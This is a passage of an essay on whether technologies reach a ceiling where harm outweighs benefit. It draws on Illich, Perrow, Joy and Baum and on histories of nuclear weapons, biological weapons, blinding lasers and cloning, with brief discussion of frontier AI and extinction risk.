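# Do technologies reach a point where risk outweighs reward, and is AI such a technology?

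## What does it mean to say that a technology has a ceiling?

A technology has a ceiling if, beyond some level, developing it further does more harm than good. People have said this of nuclear bombs, engineered pathogens, human cloning and supersonic airliners, and many now say it of artificial intelligence. A social critic, a sociologist, a computer scientist and a risk researcher published four well-known versions of the idea between 1973 and 2014, and only the last two considered AI.

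The claim applies to a line of invention, meaning a series of steps that increase some capability of a technology, such as the speed of airliners or the yield of bombs. For AI, each step is a new generation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A step's marginal benefit is the benefit that it alone adds, and its marginal risk is the expected harm that it alone adds. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so a certain loss of 15 counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,500. The ceiling is the level of capability beyond which the next step adds more expected harm than benefit.

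Most arguments for a ceiling rely on saturation, which means that benefits level off as a capability grows. Doubling the speed of a ten-hour journey saves the traveller five hours, and doubling it again saves another two and a half. If noise, fuel use and danger keep growing with speed, at some point they outweigh the time left to save.

### A line of invention in five steps

Suppose a line of invention has five steps, with benefits and expected harms in the same arbitrary unit.

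| Step | Benefit added | Harm added | Total benefit | Total harm | Balance so far | Harm added if safety work cuts it by 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 39 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 4 | 56 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 70 | 12 | 58 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 27 | 48 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 77 | 57 | 20 | 9 |

The fourth step adds a benefit of 5 and a harm of 15, so it is the first step not worth taking, and the ceiling lies just after step three. The total benefit after all five steps is still greater than the total harm, 77 against 57. A defender could therefore truthfully say that the technology has done more good than harm, even though the last two steps were a mistake that reduced the net benefit from 58 to 20. A critic would also be wrong to treat the bad fourth step as proof that the whole technology was a bad idea.

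Safety work can move a ceiling. If it cuts every harm by 70 percent, the harm from the fourth step falls to 4.5, slightly less than the benefit. The fifth step would still do more harm than good (9 against 2) unless safety work removed more than 93 percent of its original harm.

Ceilings are also easy to misplace. The third step has an estimated benefit of 10 and an estimated harm of 8, so if the true harm is a little over a quarter higher than estimated, the ceiling drops by a step. Estimates of rare disasters can miss by far more than that. Before the loss of the Challenger in 1986, Space Shuttle managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a mission at about 1 in 100,000 or better, while engineers and technicians who worked with the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. Ohio University's *Book Review*, course notes on Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, describes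 this gap, which the physicist Richard Feynman brought to light. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in catastrophic failure.

The result in the table depends on the benefits shrinking and on no later step bringing a large one. If every step added 40, all five would be worth taking and there would be no ceiling among them. If the fifth step brought 50 instead of 2, steps four and five together would bring 55 against 45, so the bad fourth step would be worth taking to reach the fifth. Anyone who claims that a technology has a ceiling is therefore also making a claim about the steps after the next one, which nobody has built yet.

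Weighing benefits against harms in this way assumes that people survive to receive the benefits. An irreversible harm is one that people cannot correct afterward, and human extinction is the extreme case. Two technologies can have the same expected harm but very different risk profiles. A risk profile covers how likely the harms are, how large the worst of them is, who bears them, whether anyone can undo them, and whether they shrink with experience. A technology that kills a few people each year, and fewer as engineers learn, has a different risk profile from one that will probably kill nobody but could kill everyone.

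### Why lines of invention stop

People may stop developing a technology at its ceiling, or pass the ceiling without noticing. They may also stop for unrelated reasons. A physical limit holds no matter what people want or spend. For example, no heat engine can turn all of its heat into work. Cost is the limit when the next step would work and harm nobody, but buyers will not pay for it. A political ban can be set at a ceiling, well below it, or on a technology that has none.

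These cases all look alike from the outside, because in each one development stops. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for widely varying reasons. Builders in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the development of French hovertrains. Nuclear-powered aircraft failed because of both risk and cost, so it is hard to say whether the risk alone would have stopped them.

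Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that one could develop or use. Maas thinks that historians and strategists undercount it, because weapons that governments turned down get little attention and later observers tend to assume they would never have worked. He concedes that decision-makers did drop some projects because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. A past case therefore counts in favour of ceilings only if the next step was feasible and affordable, and people turned it down because of the harm they expected. Even then, the case shows only that they believed there was a ceiling, and they may have been wrong about where it was.

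A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. People write thresholds down in advance and can set them anywhere, so a threshold may be below or above the real ceiling.

### Is a ceiling a fact of nature?

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Ivan Illich (1973) wrote that every enterprise has a "natural scale", and that growth past a certain point on it first defeats the enterprise's own purpose and then threatens society. "Natural" suggests that the ceiling is a fact about the technology, like the boiling point of water. If so, finding it would be a job for scientists, and two honest investigators with enough data would agree on where it is.

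For most technologies, the ceiling shifts as defences change. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers the most extreme kind of ceiling, which he calls a recipe for ruin, meaning a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He points out that whether such recipes exist depends not only on the laws of physics but also on the surroundings and on the order in which technologies arrive. A pathogen that would devastate one population would do little harm to another that has immunity. Long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield is developed before many countries have them. Nielsen allows that some recipes could be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against under any circumstances. His example is a cheap method for making a large black hole on the Earth's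 surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes easily made self-replicating nanomachines more seriously. A dominant recipe would set a ceiling that is close to a fact of nature.

Even people who accept every number in the table can place the ceiling differently, because the benefit and the harm may fall on different people. If the developer collects all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, step four brings it a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1.5, so its ceiling is one step higher than society's. If it bears only a twentieth, the fifth step is also worth taking, with a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1.5. People who live next door, bear some of the harm and get none of the benefit would stop before step one.

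People also weigh the same number of deaths differently. According to Ohio University's notes on Perrow, a standard risk assessment treats fifty deaths on a state's roads over a holiday weekend as equal to fifty deaths in a town of a hundred people, although the town has lost half its inhabitants. The notes also describe polls in which experts and the public rated thirty activities. The two groups largely agreed on which activities were voluntary, familiar, dreaded or potentially catastrophic, but disagreed on how risky each was overall. More data would not have settled that disagreement, because experts went by death counts while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and effects on future generations.

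It is therefore sensible to read "natural" in a limited sense. Given the defences available at a particular time, the facts largely determine how benefit and harm grow from step to step, but the point where harm overtakes benefit depends on whose harm counts and how much.

### Ceilings on speed and on medicine

Illich's own position is close to this one, though his prose often suggests otherwise. His central idea is that institutions pass through two watersheds. He dates medicine's first to about 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. The gains of that period came from simple means such as clean water, quinine and insulin, and anyone could measure them. He puts the second watershed in the mid-1950s. As medicine approached it, each further step in professionalizing care did less good, at least as measured by the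 physical well-being of the largest number of people. After it, further expansion did more harm than good, bringing more suffering to more people through drug-resistant microbes, illnesses caused by treatment, and lives prolonged on machines. In the terms used above, benefits saturate before an institution reaches its ceiling.

In *Energy and Equity*, an essay that first ran in *Le Monde* the same year, Illich set a ceiling for transport of 15 miles an hour. Once some form of public transport went faster than that, he claimed, fairness declined and people grew shorter of time. Fast vehicles take up space and money, and clinics, shops and jobs move apart to suit those who ride in them. People on foot can no longer reach what they need and have to buy transport too. Above the critical speed, nobody saves time without making somebody else lose it. Illich counted the hours that a typical American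 man spent on his car, including time in traffic, time parking, and time at work earning the money for fuel, instalments and insurance. He arrived at 1,600 hours a year for 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour, which is roughly walking pace. He accepted slow motor vehicles as an aid to the old, the sick and long-distance travellers, provided they did not crowd out walking and cycling.

The obvious objection is that nobody can weigh the benefits against the harms, as Illich more or less admits. He grants that society has no quantitative standard for adding up loneliness, frustration and prolonged suffering, and that little research existed on how vehicles affect people's use of time. He based his threshold of 15 miles an hour on what he calls limited information. His most famous figure, for the average speed of a car, does not hold up well either. A writer for Resilience who admired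 the essay worked out that, in the mid-1980s, owning a car instead of a bicycle would have cost about six weeks' wages a year, or 240 hours of work at forty hours a week. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes another 300 hours. Dividing the distance by the total of 540 hours gives about 14 miles an hour, which is three times Illich's result but still no faster than a decent cyclist. Even a correct average would not locate the ceiling, which depends on what the next increase in speed adds. On medicine, he seems wrong about at least the date, since life expectancy in rich countries kept rising for decades after 1955.

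Illich proposed that people first recognise that some limit is needed, then use analysis and experiment to find the range in which it falls. Each community would then decide politically how much inequality and hurry it will accept in exchange for speed. He insisted that no expert can set the figure. On this approach, the idea of a ceiling doesn't require an exact figure, but it is also much less striking, because Illich can't claim to have discovered a ceiling that each community chooses for itself.

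### Which technologies to abandon

Illich's harms come from machines that work as intended. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, studied harm on a different scale, from failures that kill hundreds of people at once or shorten the lives of thousands or millions. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems are bound to have such accidents whatever their operators do, because they combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small, separate failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads immediately to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Accidents in such a system are "normal" in that they follow from how people built it, though they may be rare.

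Since careful management could not eliminate these accidents, Perrow wanted a way to decide which systems to keep. According to Ohio University's notes, he charted technologies by their catastrophic potential and the cost of their alternatives, then divided the chart into three regions. Society should abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, a group in which he put nuclear weapons and, more controversially, nuclear power. It should restrict a middle group, whose alternatives cost more or whose benefits justify some risk; his examples include some marine transport and DNA research. It should tolerate and improve the rest, including mining, air traffic control and chemical plants.

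Chemical plants clearly have high catastrophic potential. In December 1984, months after Perrow's book came out, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed some 2,000 people at once and perhaps 8,000 more later. The industry stays out of the chart's region for abandonment because doing without it would cost so much. Perrow's chart thus corrects a weakness in the simple five-step sum, where "benefit" might be taken to mean everything that a technology provides. The benefit that counts is the margin over the next best way of getting the same thing. A technology can therefore cross into the region for abandonment even if its own dangers stay the same, merely because somebody has invented a cheap substitute. However, Perrow's test judges technologies whole, so it offers little help in deciding at which step to stop.

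Perrow's main opponents are researchers who study "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems for long periods with few serious accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they point to: leaders who put safety first, redundant channels, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, rehearsal of imagined failures, and learning from near misses. If these work, the accidents Perrow considers inevitable are the result of bad management.

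Perrow's side answers the items on that list. Redundancy makes a system more complex and so creates new kinds of accident; a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Tightly coupled systems also need operators to take only actions whose consequences engineers have analysed, which conflicts with giving authority to the people on the spot. Learning is patchy too. Perrow (2011) recalled that the American workplace safety agency inspected a sister plant in West Virginia shortly after the Bhopal disaster and found it in good order. Nine months later a leak there put about 135 people in hospital, and the same inspectors found "an accident waiting to happen".

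This is a good answer to anyone who thinks care can eliminate the risk, but a weaker one to someone who thinks care can reduce it enough. In the five-step example, cutting the risk by 70 percent was enough to make the fourth step worthwhile, and Perrow himself assumes that effort reduces harm when he advises tolerating and improving most technologies. The two schools differ over how much the risk can be cut in the worst systems, which has to be settled case by case.

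### Giving up a technology in advance

Unlike Perrow, who worked from accident reports, the computer scientist Bill Joy was writing about machines that did not yet exist. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) surveyed several emerging technologies, including AI, and argued that no defence against them would work. The only realistic course Joy saw was relinquishment, a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Maas, who quotes the line in Verfassungsblog, considers Joy's account of the particular dangers partly out of date but thinks his question still matters. Relinquishment means restraining a technology before anyone has evidence of harm. Acting that early is difficult, but it is also the appeal of the approach, because once a technology has done irreversible harm, the evidence comes too late to use.

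Critics say that restraint cannot work. A powerful technology brings military and commercial advantages, so those who give it up leave it to less scrupulous developers, and a worldwide ban is hard to negotiate and harder to enforce. Maas replies that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by his count, and abandoned most of them. He says the record is imperfect, but better than a theory of pure self-interest would predict and better than many people expected at the time. He does not claim that it carries over easily to AI. Several conditions that helped in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products, control by a single institution, or public aversion, are weaker or missing for AI.

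The mathematician John von Neumann raised a deeper difficulty in "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), which Nielsen excerpts. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, a society could not relinquish only the dangerous techniques. It would have to give up whole branches of science, including their medicines and energy sources. Von Neumann saw no safeguard except patience and a long run of small, correct decisions. Nielsen's dominant recipes suggest that this advice has a limit. If a discovery would let any small group cause a catastrophe, and no defence could catch up, then day-to-day judgement after the discovery is useless and suppressing that branch of science may be the only protection left. Relinquishment therefore makes sense only in narrow cases, and "too dangerous" in Joy's phrase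 has to mean something like "beyond any defence". People disagree about whether particular technologies meet that description.

### When the stake is civilisation

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Seth Baum (2014) defines a great downside dilemma as a choice about whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if all goes well but may destroy civilisation if it does not. Baum compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is penniless and has a disease that the money could cure might reasonably accept. The gamble is the same for both, so the right choice depends on what their lives would be like without it.

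Baum's historical example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they thought the chance exceptionally small, and the test went ahead. His examples for the future are AI and stratospheric geoengineering, which would spread particles high in the atmosphere to block sunlight and cool the planet. The particles drop out within about five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise rapidly again and harm a population already in crisis. Baum cites estimates of the risk of nuclear war that range from 0.1 to 1 percent a year. A programme to hold off global warming might well need to last three hundred years, and over that period those rates compound to about 26 and 95 percent.

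Baum has in mind an AI system as broadly capable as a human being, which might then design a better one. Repeated, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On some accounts it ends in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Baum imagines a machine with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population at no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same whether or not the machine is used. If the odds shift to 51 to 49 in favour of success, maximising expected population means switching the machine on, though few people would. Following that rule ten times raises the expected population by about 22 percent but leaves roughly one chance in 840 that anybody is alive. Expected harm, which is used to define a ceiling,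 is therefore a poor guide by itself when one of the possible harms is irreversible.

Some would conclude that no benefit could justify even a small chance of extinction, because the loss includes every future generation as well as the present one. Baum comes close to saying this about geoengineering. If civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not a sudden rebound, he writes, it may be best to endure the warming, however painful it gets and however unlikely the rebound. On AI, he replies that abstaining is not safe either. If the machine has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity without it has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else that a successful machine would prevent, then launching it raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent.

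The reply's arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a flat ban on extinction risk gives no guidance when every option carries some. How far it supports launching depends on numbers that nobody has, and on there being only two options. Baum names others. The decision can wait, and cutting emissions or poverty would make the gamble less tempting by improving life without it. With Joy's proposal in mind, he also asks whether humanity would be willing to give up much of its computing technology to avoid a catastrophe, given how much of the economy runs on the same hardware and software. Sustainable design, nuclear fusion and space colonisation seem to him to offer large benefits with no comparable danger, so technological progress doesn't always carry a great downside.

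Some people think frontier AI has no ceiling because its benefits, unlike those of all earlier lines of invention, do not run out. Others think we might not survive its failures, so earlier inventions are the wrong reference class (the set of past cases used to judge a new one) and their record is falsely reassuring.

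## Did weapons stop growing because they became too dangerous?

The most powerful nuclear bomb of 1961 was about 3,300 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima in 1945. Bombs then became smaller, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing for another 25 years. Governments gave up the largest bombs mainly because several smaller ones did more damage for the same weight. Governments also worried about the danger of the largest bombs, and this helped to end the tests that such bombs needed.

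Buyers want a weapon to harm the enemy, so they count that harm as a benefit. For them, a weapon is "too dangerous" when it puts their own people and allies at too much risk from accidents, fallout (the radioactive dust that an explosion spreads) or retaliation.

### From Hiroshima to 50 megatons and back

A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, measured in thousands of tons (kilotons) or millions of tons (megatons). The first nuclear bombs split heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses that kind of explosion to fuse light atoms, which adds far more energy. In *An unearthly spectacle*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2021) traces yields up to the Soviet test of October 1961, the largest human-made explosion. Today's American submarine warheads have yields of 90 and 455 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Nuclear Weapons Ban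 Monitor's *United States of America* also lists one of 8 kilotons.

| Weapon | Yield | Compared with Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | 20 kilotons | 1.3 |
| First US hydrogen device, 1952 | 10 megatons | 670 |
| Largest US test, 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| Largest US bomb ever in service, early 1960s | about 25 megatons | 1,700 |
| Largest Soviet test, 1961 | 50 megatons | 3,300 |
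| Largest US bomb in service in 2021 | 1.2 megatons | 80 |
| Larger US submarine warhead today | 455 kilotons | 30 |
| Standard US submarine warhead today | 90 kilotons | 6 |
| Smallest US submarine warhead today | 8 kilotons | 0.5 |

The United States built about 500 weapons of 25 megatons each, according to *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012), and the Soviet Union put warheads of similar yield on missiles.

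Fear of harm did reduce the yield of the 1961 test. The Soviet design was for 100 megatons. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge, had calculated in 1958 that each megaton of even a "clean" bomb would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years. He replaced the uranium in the bomb's last stage with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. He also hoped that a record explosion would make further atmospheric tests unnecessary, but the Soviet Union continued them for another year.

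### Why size stopped paying

The radius within which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A tenfold increase in yield therefore multiplies the radius by about 2.2 and the area by about 4.6. Wellerstein gives a radius of 9.4 miles for medium damage from a 10-megaton bomb and 20.3 miles for a 100-megaton bomb. He calls the larger bomb only a little more than twice as damaging, which is true of the radius, but the damaged area is more than four times as large.

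By the same rule, a 1-megaton bomb would do medium damage out to about 4.4 miles, an area of about 60 square miles. A 10-megaton bomb would cover about 280 square miles, while ten 1-megaton bombs, spaced so that their circles don't overlap, would cover about 600. The damaged area keeps growing as a bomb gets bigger, but each extra megaton adds less. The first megaton covers 60 square miles, the next nine add about 24 each on average, and the ninety after that add about 11 each.

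A bomb's weight rises roughly in line with its yield, so several small bombs weigh about as much as one large bomb with the same total yield. But they destroy a larger area. In general, splitting a fixed yield into *n* equal bombs multiplies the area destroyed by the cube root of *n*. Once engineers could fit several warheads on one missile and send each to its own target, smaller warheads became a cheaper and better substitute for the single giant bomb.

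Better aim lowered yields further. To destroy a hardened target such as a missile silo, a warhead's radius of severe damage must be at least as large as the distance by which it misses, so the yield needed rises with the cube of that distance. A warhead that lands twice as close needs an eighth of the yield, and one that lands ten times as close needs a thousandth.

The cube-root rule has exceptions. Heat from a large explosion spreads more effectively than blast, so bombs meant to start fires lose less efficiency as they get bigger. Very large bombs also keep an advantage against bunkers deep underground. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense privately considered them "significantly superior" for that purpose, while officials told the public they were pointless.

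### Teller's ten-gigaton bomb

None of this discouraged Edward Teller, one of the two designers of the American hydrogen bomb. In July 1954 he told the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission about two projects at his Livermore laboratory. A 1,000-megaton device called Gnomon would set off a second one, Sundial, with a yield of 10,000 megatons. A 1963 study estimated that a bomb of that size, exploding 28 miles up, could start fires across an area the size of France.

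The advisers were shocked. According to minutes quoted by Wellerstein, one said that the bomb "would contaminate the earth", while their chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, dismissed the talk as an advertising stunt. Norris Bradbury, who directed the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, objected to large yields in general on more practical grounds. He saw little left to do at high yields once the country could routinely make a 3-megaton warhead that was easy to deliver, and he wanted new designs to be small.

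Work on Teller's bomb went somewhat further than the drawing board, although Verfassungsblog counts it among the weapons left there. Livermore had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. Censors have blacked out almost every word of the reports that Wellerstein obtained, so the exact reason the project ended remains unknown.

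In 1958 the Air Force asked for a study of bombs between 100 and 1,000 megatons, and its staff concluded that the largest "might be feasible but not desirable". Lethal radioactivity might drift beyond the enemy's borders, and even testing the weapon might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force put off taking a position. This comes close to a limit set by danger, since the staff thought such a bomb might be possible and hesitated because of the harm. But the harm was also a military defect, because a weapon that poisons its owner's allies is hard to use. A large enough bomb is too dangerous to be useful at all. During the war Teller had reportedly kept a list of imaginary bombs on a blackboard, with a method of delivery for each, and the method for the largest was "Backyard", since it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off.

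Below that size they no longer coincided, and danger mattered less. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, wanted a 60-megaton bomb and made it a top priority in 1957. When a member of the Atomic Energy Commission questioned its morality, President Eisenhower ordered a study. The study advised against the bomb, largely because of the bad publicity it would bring, and found no moral difference between large bombs and other weapons of mass destruction. Eisenhower then limited the total yield of the 1958 test series to 15 megatons, which ruled out testing the new bomb.

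### The price of a test ban

The Soviet test of 1961 revived American interest in very high-yield bombs. In March 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally asked for the highest yield a B-52 bomber could carry. Later that year they had to choose between such bombs and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. The fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, too large to contain in any hole people can dig. McNamara chose the treaty and told Congress that the country had "no great interest" in very high yields.

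Public fear of fallout was a large part of the case for the treaty, so danger did help to stop the growth of yields. The treaty was also easy to accept, since the armed forces could get most of what they wanted from smaller bombs. American officials kept preparing for a giant test in case the Soviet Union broke the agreement, and the special test casings stayed in use for training for about a decade. Wellerstein concludes that the two governments turned away from massive bombs because these were "harder to use" and made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller weapons did not. In his view, the destructive power itself did not deter them.

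The size of the American arsenal supports his view. In 1960, its weapons had a combined yield of about 20,000 megatons, twice that of the 10,000-megaton bomb that had shocked Teller's audience. If the government had rejected that bomb because so much explosive power was too dangerous, it would have had to explain why it accepted twice as much spread across thousands of weapons. The total fell below 5,000 megatons only in the early 1990s, and by 2021 it was probably around 2,000.

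### More warheads and fewer limits

Warhead numbers peaked much later than yields did. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By the start of 2026 nine countries had about 12,187, most of them in Russia (5,420) and the United States (5,042). Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended. Danger motivated some of the cuts, but it had been just as obvious during the decades when totals were rising.

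The decline in nuclear warheads is nearly over. The total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. According to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, about 9,745 warheads were available for military use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. They estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads over that year and expect it to keep growing. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert.

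The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. President Putin offered to keep to the main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement, but President Trump rejected the offer (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Just before the treaty expired, Knox warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that the two countries would have no limits on these forces for the first time since 1972. She estimated that each could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years.

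On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on weapons and no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were hard for him to make. Some Cold War safeguards still operate. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* mentions a Russian-American agreement to give notice of certain missile launches, and round-the-clock centres in both countries for urgent messages. These measures make an accidental war less likely but do not remove any weapons.

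Restraint has worked better at limiting how many countries have the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Thierry (2026), in a social media thread against the idea that technologies are inevitable, credits treaties and export controls. These helped, but the governments that gave up their weapons or plans had various reasons. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Taiwan stopped in 1988 under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the threats on its borders faded and its government sought a way out of isolation. For these countries, the bomb's drawbacks had come to outweigh its benefits, but we can learn little from their choices about how large or numerous the weapons of the existing nuclear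 powers can become.

### Nuclear aircraft and the nuclear ramjet

The United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. Between 1955 and 1957, a converted bomber made 47 flights with a small reactor on board, though the reactor never powered the plane. Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was still very remote.

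Danger contributed to that failure. The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, which made the plane slow, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. Engineers could have accepted those problems for a plane that did something no other weapon could. But by 1961 ordinary bombers could refuel in the air and long-range missiles were entering service. The plane failed because it cost too much and had no military use, and the danger added to its cost.

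The nuclear ramjet missile got closer to working. A reactor would heat incoming air and shoot it out the back, driving the missile at about three times the speed of sound for thousands of miles. Livermore ran a full-scale reactor for it on the ground in Nevada in May 1964. Two months later the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the project, known as Pluto, after spending about $260 million. Ballistic missiles could reach the same targets in half an hour, were harder to stop and cost less. The reactor had no shielding and would have released radioactive particles as it flew, so nobody could find a safe place to test it in flight. Some officials also feared that such a provocative weapon would push the Soviet Union to build its own.

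Redundancy seems to explain the end of the ramjet better than risk does, because the ballistic missile had removed the reason for accepting the risk. Risk certainly mattered, and Verfassungsblog attributes the end of the ramjet and several other American projects to worries about risk and to treaty commitments. Russia has since found a reason to accept the danger that made Pluto so hard to test. It presents its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, as a way around American missile defences. Kristensen and Korda report that the missile flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and that it is probably still years from service.

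### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of its stocks. He justified the decision by saying that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had given American specialists good reason to think the weapons would work. Developing them further was therefore feasible, and it was cheap by military standards.

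Nixon's advisers also reasoned that biological weapons added little to the country's strength, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that showing they worked would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had dropped its offensive programme in the 1950s for similar reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but included no system of inspection.

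The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and they prepared agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The truth about the programme came out only after scientists defected and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

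Danger best explains the American decision to give up biological weapons, though having nuclear weapons meant the country lost much less by it. Of these cases, this is the strongest evidence that weapons can reach a point where risk outweighs reward, because a government gave up a weapon it believed would work and cited the prospect of uncontrollable harm as its reason. The Soviet government had access to much the same biology but continued developing the weapons. Either it judged that the risk did not yet outweigh the reward, or it valued a secret advantage more than the safety of its own citizens, and without inspections the treaty could not stop it.

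### Weather warfare and blinding lasers

From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Laos and neighbouring areas. The aim was to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Nobody could establish how much extra rain fell, since the region is very wet anyway. Journalists exposed the operation in 1971 and 1972, the flights ended in July 1972, and the Senate then pressed for a ban. The resulting convention, which opened for signature in 1977, forbids hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

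The flights stopped almost five years before this treaty was ready to sign, although Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending these programmes. The flights ended because their results were too doubtful to be militarily useful, and embarrassment at their exposure was the immediate cause. The treaty may still have value if techniques improve, because governments gave up a powerful method of attack before they had one. It does not restrict peaceful cloud seeding, which many countries still practise.

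Blinding lasers did work. By the mid-1990s China was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight at long range, and the American army was developing one too. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The following month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that banned the use and transfer of such weapons. It took effect in 1998. The documented reason for the ban was that permanent blindness seemed cruel, a worse injury than war required. The Red Cross and other campaigners also feared that a cheap, silent device would spread to criminals and terrorists.

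Thierry concludes that rivals can agree not to use a weapon that works. They did so with blinding lasers, mainly because of the expected harm to individual victims. The lasers did not threaten the armies themselves or civilisation. But armies gave up very little, because they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. They also have many other ways of putting soldiers out of action.

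## Have scientists stopped lines of research because of the danger?

Scientists have stopped or held back at least five lines of research because they feared the results. Restraint has lasted longest in human cloning, where nobody has produced a confirmed birth in the nearly thirty years since researchers cloned a sheep. It was shortest in recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, where scientists called a pause in July 1974 and agreed to end most of it seven months later. In most of these fields, researchers could get much of the benefit in a safer way, so they gave up little by stopping. The main exception is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

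### Cloned babies and edited embryos

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that its researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain. European governments began signing a treaty against cloning people in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Some American states ban reproductive cloning, but Congress has never banned it.

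These laws forbid starting a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo, which is probably feasible. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two live macaques after placing 79 cloned embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. At that rate, one human birth would take about forty embryos and ten women, most of whom would lose the pregnancy or never become pregnant. Danger was only part of the case for the bans, because many people objected to copying a person even if it were safe.

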